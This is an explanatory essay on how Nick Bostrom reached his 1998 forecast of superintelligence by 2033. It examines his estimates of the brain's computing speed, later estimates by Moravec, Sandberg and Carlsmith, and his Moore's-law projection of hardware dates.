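# Nick Bostrom's 1998 estimate of superintelligence by 2033: how it was made and how it has held up

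## What Bostrom claimed in 1998 and what the argument needs

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a case for believing that superhuman artificial intelligence would exist "within the first third of the next century". He wrote the paper in 1997 and published it in 1998, so he meant by 2033. In a 2008 postscript, he named that year himself and put the chance of superintelligence by then below 50%.

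The paper is about twenty journal pages long, and most of it concerns computer hardware and the brain. Bostrom estimated how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain and when such computers would exist. He then asked where the software would come from, how soon machines would move past the human level, and whether people would want to build them.

### The author and his first readers

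Bostrom was then a doctoral student in philosophy at the London School of Economics, where he studied from 1996 to 2000. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, his first degree, at Gothenburg, covered philosophy, mathematical logic and artificial intelligence. He then studied physics and wrote a master's thesis in London in computational neuroscience, the mathematical study of how nerve cells process information. The superintelligence paper was separate from his doctoral work. His doctoral thesis, *Observational selection effects and probability* (2000), is about how to reason from evidence that has been filtered by the conditions needed for an observer to exist.

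Bostrom's first readers were the Extropians, an email community of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to improve human biology and radically lengthen human life. In *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a book chapter on Bostrom, Tom Ough places him and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg in this community from the 1990s. Bostrom thanked Sandberg in the paper for comments on earlier versions. He also thanked Hal Finney and Robin Hanson, whose messages to the Extropians' email list appear in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

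Most of these readers already accepted the conclusion. On 5 October 1997, in a message to the list titled *Genius dogs*, Bostrom announced that he was writing a paper to explain in detail why most of the group thought superintelligence might well arrive "within 30 or 40 years or sooner". Counted from 1997, 30 to 40 years gives 2027 to 2037, which includes the 2033 date. He also planned to discuss what a superintelligence might do and whether people could control it, but the finished paper has only a few lines on that.

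In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, an essay first dated April 1997 and last changed in September 1998, Bostrom gave superintelligence a better than even chance of arriving within 40 years. He gave no such probability in the superintelligence paper until its 2008 postscript.

### How the text changed

Version 1.1 of Bostrom's paper (1997) is dated 10 December 1997. The *International Journal of Futures Studies* published it in 1998, in its second volume. Bostrom revised the text and added a postscript on 25 October 1998, then added others on 28 August 2000, 30 October 2005 and 12 March 2008. The first three postscripts mainly cover news about supercomputers, chips and brain research. In the last, he explained what he had meant by the claim.

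Bostrom restated the hardware part of the argument in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, a 2003 article in the journal *Futures*. The journal *Linguistic and Philosophical Investigations* reprinted the original paper in 2006. The abstract on the publisher's page for the reprint still has "the next century", which a new reader in 2006 would have taken to mean the twenty-second. Bostrom corrected the phrase to "this century" in the 2008 postscript.

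Between December 1997 and the revised text, Bostrom changed the vocabulary more than the argument. Version 1.1 uses the word "artilect", short for artificial intellect, and discusses a possible "artilect revolution". It also includes the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's prediction that the dispute over building such machines might end in a big war between their supporters and opponents. Bostrom cut all of this, along with a sentence in the conclusion saying that he expected nanotechnology, the construction of machines at the scale of molecules, to bring superintelligence quickly. Removing that sentence did not weaken the argument, since he had told the Extropians in October that he wanted to make the case without nanotechnology.

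Bostrom added a paragraph on why companies do not count as superintelligent, and he gave more reasons for thinking that superintelligence would follow soon after human-level AI. He did not change the numbers. Version 1.1 has the same two estimates of the brain's speed, the same hardware dates and the same allowance for neuroscience. The forecast therefore dates from December 1997, and Bostrom was counting his "fifteen years" from then.

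### What counts as superintelligence

Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He explicitly counted social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that beats every human at chess, or even at mathematics, does not meet this standard if it is ordinary at everything else. The definition allows a superintelligence to be built in any way, whether as a digital computer, a network of computers or brain tissue grown in a laboratory, and does not require it to be conscious.

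Bostrom did not count large companies or the scientific community as superintelligent, although they can do things that no single person can. He did not regard them as intellects, and he pointed out that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For instance, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

His wording varied a little from text to text. In *Predictions from Philosophy?* he set the bar slightly higher and asked for a system that outdoes people "in every way", presumably in art and literature too. In an *FAQ* entry on superintelligence (1998) that he posted to the Extropians in August 1998, the definition is almost the same as in the paper, and he used the entry to separate two cases:

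- Weak superintelligence is a mind with roughly human abilities that runs much faster than a brain. At a thousand times human speed it could think a thousand times as many thoughts in a day.
- Strong superintelligence is better in kind as well as faster. Bostrom's comparison was with a dog's brain, which no amount of speeding up would turn into the equivalent of a human one.

He warned that the line between the two might not be sharp. Human-level AI, which comes before both, is an artificial system that matches human intellectual performance in all areas.

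### Units, and running a mind versus training one

Bostrom measured computing speed in "ops", or operations per second, and wrote Tops for a trillion (10^12) ops. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 Tops. A good personal computer of that year ran at a little over 100 MIPS, where 1 MIPS is a million instructions per second. If one instruction counts as one operation, the supercomputer was roughly 15,000 times faster.

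Engineers now usually measure computer speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, in a format that can hold fractions. Bostrom used ops and FLOP/s roughly interchangeably. In 2005, for example, he took the speed of a brain-simulation computer in flops and scaled it up to a whole brain in ops without converting. This is imprecise, but his two estimates for the brain differ by a factor of 1,000, so a small error in the units matters little.

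Running compute is the speed a finished system needs to think in real time. Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce the system. If a system needed a year on a 10^14 FLOP/s machine to learn its job, its training compute would be about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, while its running compute might still be only 10^14 FLOP/s. Bostrom's figures for the brain are all speeds, and he gave no figure for the total needed for learning.

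Bostrom used Moore's law to estimate when computers would reach given speeds. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noted in 1965 that the number of components on a given area of chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he predicted a doubling every two years from then on. Bostrom reasonably complained that the law is unclear, because people disagree about the doubling time and about whether it applies to the density of components or the speed of the chip. He settled on exponential growth in the computing power that a fixed, inflation-adjusted sum of money buys, because he thought computers might keep improving by means other than smaller transistors.

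He used two doubling times for computing power throughout the paper: 18 months, the usual figure, and 12 months, which the latest data suggested. Over ten years, computing power grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 12 months, but only about 100-fold if it doubles every 18 months. He therefore gave his hardware dates as ranges.

### The steps of the argument

Put in order, the argument has six steps.

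1. **Brain speed.** A computer needs between 10^14 and 10^17 ops to match a human brain. The low figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with robot vision, and the high one from Bostrom's own count of signals at synapses, the junctions between nerve cells.
2. **Matching hardware.** If Moore's law holds, the fastest supercomputers reach the low figure a few years into the new century and the high figure within its first quarter.
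3. **Access.** AI researchers do not get the fastest machines first. In 1997 the US government had a 3 Tops computer on order for $94 million, for work on its nuclear weapons. Bostrom allowed up to a decade before machines as fast as a brain reached people working on general AI.
4. **Software.** Researchers learn from neuroscience which rules the brain uses for learning and what structure it has at birth. They build these into a computer, attach cameras and microphones, and let it learn as a child does. Bostrom called this the bottom-up approach. He contrasted it with projects such as CYC, whose staff had spent over a decade typing facts into an encyclopedia-like database.
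5. **From human level to superintelligence.** AI systems help to build better AI systems, faster processors speed them up, and one system can copy skills that another has learned. Bostrom concluded that superintelligence would come soon after human-level AI.
6. **The will to build it.** Every improvement along the way pays, and armed forces want the technology too. Bostrom thought that serious political opposition might arise near the human level, out of fear for the survival of the human species, but that people would probably go ahead anyway.

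All six steps depend on the assumption that a computer can do what a brain does. In the October 1997 message, Bostrom assumed that an ordinary computer with enough time and memory could in principle carry out whatever the brain does. In the paper, he set aside Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose's proposal that the brain relies on quantum effects for its higher functions, calling it implausible without arguing the point.

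Bostrom did address the history of AI, because a sceptic could reply that researchers had made large promises before and then stalled in the 1970s and 1980s. He attributed these failures to slow computers, writing that AI researchers had worked for decades with about 10^6 ops, a hundred million times less than even his low estimate for the brain. On this view, the earlier failures are no evidence about what happens once the hardware is fast enough, which is why he began with hardware.

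He attached dates to some of the steps and left others without any:

| Step | Bostrom's date |
|---|---|
| Fastest supercomputers reach 10^14 ops | 2004 to 2008 |
| Fastest supercomputers reach 10^17 ops | 2015 to 2024 |
| Leading AI laboratories have machines as fast | up to ten years later |
| Neuroscientists know enough for the software | about 2012 |
| Superintelligence follows human-level AI | soon after, no year given |
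| People choose to build it | no date |
| Superintelligence exists | by 2033 |

Bostrom did not combine these figures in the paper. Hardware and neuroscience can advance at the same time, so human-level AI has to wait for whichever comes later. If the low figure for the brain is right and laboratories get their machines quickly, neuroscience comes later, in about 2012. With the high figure, a doubling of computing power every 18 months and the full ten-year wait, laboratories get their machines in 2034. The 2033 date is therefore near the slow end of Bostrom's range, which does not include the time needed to go from human-level AI to superintelligence.

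## Estimating how much computing the brain does

Bostrom's two estimates of the brain's speed, 10^14 and 10^17 ops, differ by a factor of a thousand because the lower one scales up from the retina to the whole brain, while the higher one counts signals at synapses.

### The upper bound: counting signals

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels to its synapses and there raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. Bostrom took 10^11 neurons with 5 × 10^3 synapses each, assumed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second on average, and gave each signal "say, 5 bits" of information:

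10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

Bostrom rounded the result down to 10^17 ops, dropping a factor of 2.5. At his two doubling times, hardware would take between 16 months and two years to improve by that much. He also counted every bit as an operation, although a computer adds a five-bit number to a running total in one operation. Counting one operation per signal gives a total of 5 × 10^16. Neither point matters much in a range this wide.

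Timing was a more serious problem, as Bostrom acknowledged in a note. Whether a neuron fires can depend on exactly when its inputs arrive, but 100 signals a second corresponds to time steps of 10 milliseconds. He thought 1-millisecond steps would be fine enough for nearly everything, except perhaps a few special jobs such as locating a sound by comparing input from the two ears. The shorter steps would multiply the work by ten and raise the upper bound to 10^18 ops. He left it at 10^17 because his other inputs seemed too high if anything, and he said a factor of ten would delay the later hardware date by only three to five years.

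He gave less weight to the signals that some nerve cells exchange without synapses, and to the brain's balance of neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals across synapses. A brain cannot work properly if this balance is wrong, but he thought the balance held very little information compared with the pattern of synapses.

### The lower bound: scaling up the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina because neuroscientists understand it unusually well. It has about 100 million neurons, and a million nerve fibres carry its output to the brain. Each fibre signals how the light in one small patch of the image differs across space or over time. Moravec treated this as a million detections of edges and motion, repeated about ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching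 the retina takes

10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

By his figures, the brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying the retina's computing rate by 100,000 gives 100 million MIPS, which is Bostrom's figure of 10^14 operations per second.

Moravec checked his estimate for the brain against chess. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips to process moves. A general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match its speed, which is about 1/30 of Moravec's figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain could work at 1/30 efficiency on a problem as strange as chess, which would make the two players about equal, as they were.

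The check is weak because nobody had measured the 1/30 figure for Kasparov's efficiency. The match result fits a brain that runs at 10^13 ops with an efficiency of about 1/3, and it also fits one that runs at 10^17 ops with an efficiency of about 1/33,000. Bostrom did not use the comparison. Moravec's draft book chapter *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998) gives the same retina calculation without it.

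### A slip in Bostrom's account

Bostrom wrongly described Moravec's method as working out the processing capacity of a single neuron in the well-understood region and multiplying it by the number of neurons in the brain. Moravec scaled by volume, which gives a very different answer. On Moravec's figures, the retina performs 10^9 instructions per second with 10^8 neurons, or 10 per neuron. Multiplying that by the brain's 10^11 neurons gives only 10^12 instructions per second.

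The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 ops. If Moravec had used the method Bostrom attributed to him, hardware at the lower bound would have existed when Bostrom was writing, rather than "sometime between 2004 and 2008". Bostrom also divided 10^14 ops by 10^11 neurons to get 1,000 operations per neuron per second, without noticing that this is a hundred times what Moravec's figures give for a neuron in the retina.

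The volume itself is also doubtful. Moravec described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, cites measurements from the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar that come to 0.4 cubic centimetres. With that value the brain is a little under 4,000 times as large as the retina, and Moravec's own method gives about 4 × 10^12 ops. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote this report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He applied several scaling rules to Moravec's figure for the retina:

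| Scaled by | Brain compared with retina | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Volume or mass | 4,000 to 100,000 times | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 ops |
| Number of neurons | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 10^12 to 10^13 ops |
| Number of synapses | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times | 10^14 to 10^15 ops |
| Energy use | 4,000 times | 4 × 10^12 ops |

Bostrom's lower bound is therefore at the top of the range based on volume and at the bottom of the range based on synapses. Choosing between volume and synapses changes the estimate by up to a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the gap between his two bounds.

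### Sandberg's objection and Moravec's reply

The journal that published Moravec's paper also published an exchange about it. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, complained that Moravec had not tried to anticipate objections, and Moravec agreed that he had written a popular chapter. Anders Sandberg examined the retina calculation in detail on 10 March 1998.

Sandberg doubted that the retina was representative of the rest of the brain. The retina is highly optimised, with a stereotyped layout, and it has to be flat to do its job, which lengthens the distances between cells. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and might have much more computing power. He also rejected scaling by volume, because the tissues differ, and preferred to scale by number of neurons. He estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, 1,000 to 10,000 times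 as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure "may be one or two orders of magnitude too small".

This gets the direction wrong. A ratio of 1,000 to 10,000 is smaller than Moravec's 100,000, so it lowers the estimate to between 10^12 and 10^13 ops. If Sandberg was right to count neurons, Moravec's figure was ten to a hundred times too high.

His other calculation does support a higher number. He grouped the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons, each column acting as a single unit, and rounded the result to 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 spikes a second, a computer using one instruction per spike needs 10^16 ops. That is a hundred times Moravec's estimate and a tenth of Bostrom's upper bound. The rounding matters because the number of links grows with the square of the number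 of columns. Without it, there would be 3 × 10^8 columns and the estimate would be about 9 × 10^16 ops, nearly Bostrom's upper bound.

Moravec replied on 18 March. He conceded that the retina is not typical and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing computer equivalent for one. But he defended using volume, arguing that two small neurons take the same materials and energy as one twice as large. He therefore expected evolution to get as much computation as it could out of each unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He did not know in which direction using the retina would skew his estimate. Vision is so important that evolution may have packed more computation into the retina than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. But the retina has to be thin and transparent, and brain tissue without that constraint may fit more computation into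 the same volume, which would make the estimate too low.

Moravec was more critical of counting spikes, because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful work, depending on how the parts are arranged. In his view, it was "the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". The same objection applies to Bostrom's upper bound, which also counts switching events.

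Moravec's calculation counts only the retina's detection of edges and motion, and neither of them mentioned that the retina does more. Carlsmith notes that it also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to very different light levels and signals when an expected flash fails to arrive. Researchers have since trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that a retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith used two of these models, published in 2017 and 2019, to estimate 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole human retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. Scaling these estimates up to the brain gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

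Carlsmith treated this as weak evidence for a higher number. The researchers had not tried to find the smallest network that would work, and predicting individual spikes may be harder than doing what the retina does for vision. He also noted that programs for recognising objects take in larger images and can run on about 10^10 FLOP/s, although they presumably detect edges and do much else.

### Why Bostrom expected the answer to be below the upper bound

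Bostrom wrote that the true value could not be much higher than 10^17 ops but might be much lower, mainly because the brain's signals are redundant. Single neurons are noisy, and large pools of them often have to fire together before a signal stands out, so a count of every signal includes many copies of the same message. He saw no reason to expect less redundancy in the cortex than in the retina, since evolution has had a long time to optimise a basic task like detecting edges and has presumably optimised higher thought less. Sandberg had distrusted estimates based on the retina because it is highly optimised, but Bostrom took the same fact to mean that such an estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

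Bostrom also expected that a computer could use neurons much simpler than real ones. Neuroscientists who want to reproduce a cell's chemistry and electrical behaviour can use any amount of computing to simulate it, but an engineer needs only the features of the cell's response that affect what the network as a whole does. He called simple standardised units "a good bet" but admitted that nobody knew how much of the detail was essential.

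Replacing groups of about 1,000 neurons with more efficient programs that do the same job would further reduce the computing needed. Moravec's estimate requires this. He conceded that 1,000 instructions per second is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second, and said his number was for efficient programs that imitate groups of a thousand neurons.

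Later research supports the idea that the brain is redundant better than the idea that neurons are simple. Carlsmith cites work from 2017 suggesting that about ten variables can describe most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. If that is true across the brain, a program that tracked the variables could need far less computing than one that tracked the cells. He put this possibility at the top of his list for further investigation.

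The evidence on how much computing a single neuron does is mixed. In 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to copy a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, millisecond by millisecond. The network needed seven layers and, by Carlsmith's estimate, about 10^10 FLOP/s. A brain made of such cells would need 10^21 FLOP/s. Another group had reported in 2018 that a far simpler model predicted the voltage of a simulated cortical neuron with over 90% accuracy. Researchers cannot say how accurate a model needs to be, because they do not know what task most neurons perform.

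### Why he left memory out

A computer that imitates a brain also needs enough memory to hold what the brain stores. Bostrom argued that memory would not be the bottleneck, so he could forecast from speed alone. He wrote that throughout the history of computing, memory had stayed at about one byte for each operation per second. Moravec's examples were the medium-sized computers of 1980, which had a million bytes and did a million calculations a second, and the supercomputers of 1990, which had a billion bytes and did a billion calculations a second.

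Most of the brain's memory is probably in the strengths of its synapses, and Bostrom and Moravec both allowed about one byte for each. Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 synapses would then need 5 × 10^14 bytes. With the usual ratio of memory to speed, a computer at his upper bound would have 10^17 bytes, 200 times what it needed. A computer at his lower bound would have only 10^14 bytes, a fifth of what it needed. Bostrom answered that anyone who could cut the required speed by a factor of 1,000 by merging neurons into groups could surely cut the required memory by a factor of ten. Moravec, who assumed 10^14 synapses, found that memory and speed matched exactly, and Sandberg agreed that modelling experience supported one byte per synapse.

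The argument was reasonable for 1997, but it depends on computer makers keeping to the ratio, and it leaves out how fast a machine can move data between memory and processor. According to Carlsmith, memory and data transfer often limit a simulation before arithmetic speed does. For example, Eugene Izhikevich lacked the 10,000 terabytes (10^16 bytes) he needed to store the synapses of a simulated brain, so he had to generate its wiring afresh at every time step. A slow processor only makes a simulation take longer, but too little memory prevents it from running without a workaround like this.

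### Later estimates

Bostrom's 2005 postscript added an estimate based on hearing. Researchers had by then reproduced the early stages of hearing in software, and scaling up from that work also gave 10^14 ops. This supported Moravec's estimate, which was based on sight, although both senses are specialised, peripheral systems.

The postscript also gives a much higher estimate, based on the Blue Brain project. IBM and a Swiss institute had launched the project that May, and planned to simulate a column of 10,000 detailed neurons in real time on a computer running at 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Bostrom estimated that simulating a whole brain at this level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 ops. He must have multiplied by a million columns, which contain 10^10 neurons. The 10^11 neurons of his original estimate would fill ten million columns and need about 2 × 10^20 ops. He may have meant to count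 only the cortex, but he did not say so. He also based the estimate on the speed of the project's computer, though nobody had yet shown that the simulation needed all of that speed or that it would be enough.

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a report on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a particular brain into software. They gave a separate estimate for each level of biological detail, ranging from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s in Carlsmith's summary. In an informal poll at a workshop on the subject, attendees, who were not a random sample of neuroscientists, favoured a level between a network of spiking neurons, at 10^18, and a model that includes the cell's chemical metabolism, at 10^25. Carlsmith thought the 10^18 figure was inconsistent with the method used for the other estimates, because 10^15 synapses, each needing 10 operations per update and updated 1,000 times a second,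 would require 10^19.

| What the computer reproduces | Estimate by | Ops or FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| The retina's function, scaled by volume | Moravec | 10^14 |
| The average activity of groups of neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^15 |
| Spikes at synapses, with simplified neurons | Carlsmith | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Every signal at every synapse | Bostrom, 1998 | 10^17 |
| A network of spiking neurons | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^18 |
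| Neurons with their branches and ion channels | Bostrom, 2005 | 2 × 10^19 |
| The chemical metabolism of cells | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^25 |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | Sandberg and Bostrom | 10^43 |

Carlsmith's report is the most thorough of these attempts. He used four methods, two of which Bostrom had also used, under other names. The mechanistic method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's parts. The functional method takes the computing needed to do the job of one brain region, which computers can already do, and scales it up to the whole brain.

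For the mechanistic method, he started from 10^14 to 10^15 synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Each spike at a synapse takes at least one FLOP, to add its effect to the receiving neuron's voltage, and he allowed up to 100 FLOP to cover complications. This gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Calculating when each neuron fires requires about the same amount again, and so do the changes at synapses during learning. He thought that other signalling, such as by hormone-like chemicals or the brain's non-neuronal cells, would add little, because most of it is slower or less precise. Since he rounded to powers of ten, his total is also 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

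The limit method is based on physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information uses a minimum amount of energy that depends only on temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits how many bits it can erase each second. Sandberg calculated this limit in 2016 as about 2 × 10^22, but he seems to have used too small a value for the minimum energy. The standard formula gives about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature, which lowers the limit to about 7 × 10^21. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that the true requirement exceeds a limit of this kind, though he did not consider the argument conclusive.

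Carlsmith's last method compares how fast information moves within brains and computers. The research group AI Impacts had used it to get an estimate of 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, but he discussed the method only briefly and did not check their work.

He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low numbers and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. Many of the older estimates he reviewed, including Bostrom's, multiply the number of synapses by firing rates, as he did. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence, because a flaw in that method would affect them all.

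### Bostrom's formula with newer measurements

Most of Bostrom's inputs have held up well. The best count of neurons, from 2009, is 86 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Bostrom's figure of 5,000 per neuron is near the middle of the usual range, 1,000 to 10,000. In 2015, Thomas Bartol and colleagues found that the synapses they measured could store at least 4.7 bits each. That is close to Bostrom's five bits, although his figure was for the information in each signal and theirs was for the information stored in the strength of a connection. Other estimates are lower, some about one bit.

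Bostrom assumed that neurons fire 100 times a second on average. Some neurons can fire faster than that, but later estimates of the average are much lower. In 2003, Peter Lennie calculated from the brain's energy supply and the energy each spike uses that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes a second. Even when he deliberately underestimated the energy per spike, he got only 0.94, and an average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1, though many of the experts he spoke to used somewhat higher rates, between 1 and 10.

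| Input | Bostrom | Newer value |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^11 | 8.6 × 10^10 |
| Synapses per neuron | 5,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| Signals per synapse per second | 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| Bits per signal | 5 | 4.7 |
| Product | 2.5 × 10^17 | 4 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^15 |

Still assuming 5,000 synapses per neuron, the result is 2 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^15 ops, and nearly all of the change comes from the firing rate. Bostrom was right to suspect that his inputs were too high. Lowering the upper bound from 10^17 to 2 × 10^15 would bring his later hardware date forward by 5.5 to 8.5 years.

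The old number can be defended if 100 a second is the rate at which a simulation updates itself, as Bostrom treated it in his note on timing. A program that recalculates every synapse every 10 milliseconds does the same work however rarely the neurons fire. With the newer counts, it still needs about 2 × 10^17 ops, or 2 × 10^18 with steps of 1 millisecond. But such a program spends nearly all its time on synapses where nothing is happening. Programmers can avoid this, and in 2009 an IBM team ran a large simulation that updated neurons at every step but synapses only when a spike reached them.

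Carlsmith's upper figure for the mechanistic method is also 10^17, but it matches Bostrom's partly by luck. Bostrom allowed each synapse 500 operations a second, based on 100 signals of five bits each. Carlsmith's high case allows 100 operations a second, based on one signal that requires 100 FLOP. Bostrom's firing rate was too high, but he allowed very little for the computation each signal triggers, so the two errors partly cancel.

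### What the number can mean

Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when you know of only one other bridge across the river. If that bridge is made of brick, you can count its bricks to learn how many are enough, but not the minimum needed. If it is made of steel, the question of how many bricks it is equivalent to has no clear answer until you say what you want to know.

Bostrom's higher figure, 10^17 ops, is meant to be enough to simulate every neuron separately in simplified form. His lower figure, 10^14 ops, is meant to be enough to match what the brain achieves, using efficient programs that need not copy its cells. Neither is a minimum, yet Bostrom treated the lower figure as one in his conclusion, where he wrote that even with very advanced optimisation the requirement "would probably not be less than about 10^14 ops". The retina calculation cannot establish that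 minimum, because it is based on what the robot-vision programs of the 1990s needed for one task, and better programs might need less.

Counting a system's parts without knowing how it works can greatly overestimate its computing power. Carlsmith tried this on the V100, an Nvidia graphics chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks 10^9 times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second, but the chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, 200,000 times less. An estimate for the brain can also be too low if the count leaves out something the brain depends on.

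The most useful figure for a forecast is the speed needed by the first system researchers manage to build, which may be far less efficient than the best possible system. Bostrom saw this difficulty in his plan to replace groups of 1,000 neurons with programs that need less computing. Researchers might not be able to work out what such a group does until they had a complete simulated brain in which to test replacements. In that case, the first human-level AI would need a speed near the upper bound, and researchers could reduce the requirement to 10^14 ops only afterwards.

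## Projecting when the fastest computers would match it

To turn a speed into a date, Bostrom extended the past growth of computing power. He did not write out a formula, but his calculation amounts to

arrival date = start date + doubling time × log2(required speed ÷ starting speed)

where log2 gives the number of times the starting speed has to double. He started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10^12 ops, and used doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

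The retina-based estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 ops, is 67 times the starting speed, or 6.1 doublings away. The fastest computers would reach it in January 2004 if their speed doubled every 12 months, or in January 2007 if it doubled every 18 months. The synapse-based estimate, 10^17 ops, is 16.0 doublings away.

| Required speed | Doublings | At 12 months each | At 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
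|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 ops | 6.1 | January 2004 | January 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 ops | 16.0 | December 2013 | December 2021 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 ops | 17.3 | April 2015 | December 2023 | none given |

One of Bostrom's dates for 10^17 is more than a year later than the formula gives, and the other is more than two years later. Both fit 2.5 × 10^17 almost exactly, the product he had before rounding down. He probably extrapolated from the unrounded figure and reported the rounded one, though he does not say so and the arithmetic is the only evidence. Also rounding the numbers of doublings up, to 7 and 18, would give all four of his dates. Starting from 1 Tops instead of 1.5 would give nearly the same dates, so it is unclear which shortcut he took, but neither gives his dates with 10^17.

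The slip makes his slowest case come out too late. With 10^17 ops, 18-month doublings and a ten-year wait for AI laboratories to get such machines, the laboratories would have them at the end of 2031 rather than in 2034.

The doubling time matters most for the upper estimate. Bostrom's two doubling times differ by six months, so over 16 doublings the longer one adds eight years to the date, roughly as much as a hundredfold error in the estimate of the brain's speed.

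### Which growth to extend

Bostrom defined Moore's law in terms of computing power per dollar rather than the density or speed of chips. Until 1997 all three had grown more or less together, so the choice hardly mattered, but he expected them to start growing at different rates.

Bostrom's calculation does not quite follow his definition. He applied the doubling times to the fastest machine in the world, whatever it cost, but record speeds also rise when governments pay for bigger machines. He thought this made little difference in the short run, since a machine only twice as fast as the record cost $94 million. In the August 2000 postscript, he wrote that what matters is how much computing power a sum such as $100 million will buy.

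The date depends heavily on the budget. Moravec plotted the computing power that $1,000 bought, using 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, and expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Bostrom's formula gives a similar date for personal computers. A good one in 1997 had about a millionth of the 10^14 ops required, and a millionfold increase takes 19.9 doublings, so personal computers would reach the required power between late 2017 and late 2027.

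Bostrom and Moravec both wrote that computing power doubled every two years at first, every 18 months from the early 1980s, and about every 12 months in the latest data. Moravec saw a hint in his graph that the doubling time would shrink further. Bostrom did not assume it would, and his fast case continues the latest pace. He had no case for a return to two-year doublings, which would have put the fastest computers at 10^14 ops in January 2010 and 10^17 ops in December 2029.

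He also left out computing over the internet. One project of the time aimed to get 10 Tops from the computers of 100,000 volunteers, which would work on a shared problem through a screen saver. Bostrom thought brain simulations could be divided among many computers well enough for this to be feasible. Starting from 10 Tops would have brought all his dates forward by 2.7 to 4.1 years, but he treated the possibility only as an extra reason to expect the trend to hold.

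### Why he trusted the trend for only fifteen years

Bostrom thought Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about 2012. Past growth would no longer be a good enough reason to expect more, though he did not predict that growth would stop then. For later dates, he wrote, forecasters would have to look at what is physically feasible, which shows what people could build if they wanted to but not when they will build it.

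Only his dates for 10^14 ops fall inside the fifteen years. By December 2012, the fastest machine would have reached 4.9 × 10^16 ops with 12-month doublings or 1.5 × 10^15 ops with 18-month doublings, both short of 10^17. His dates for 10^17 ops, 2015 and 2024, extend the trend three and twelve years beyond the period he trusted it for. He said forecasts that far ahead should have wider margins, but his range comes entirely from the two doubling times. In the conclusion he added that there was no direct reason to suppose Moore's law would fail after fifteen years, which is a weak basis for a date.

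Exponential growth has to end eventually, but the limits Bostrom cited are too remote to affect a forecast for 2033. One is the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given volume and energy can hold. The other is that a civilisation spreading through space at up to the speed of light gains volume only as the cube of time, which is far slower than exponential growth.

A much closer limit was that of the silicon technology of the day, which he expected chipmakers to reach in about 2007. He did not think growth would stop there. It had already survived the changes from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors, to integrated circuits and to chips with very large numbers of components. He listed several candidates for the next step:

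- finer patterns on the chip, drawn with extreme ultraviolet light, X-rays or electron beams
- bigger chips, or chips with several layers of circuits
- other materials, such as gallium arsenide, and transistors that use quantum effects
- many moderately fast processors working in parallel, which he thought suited brain-like computation

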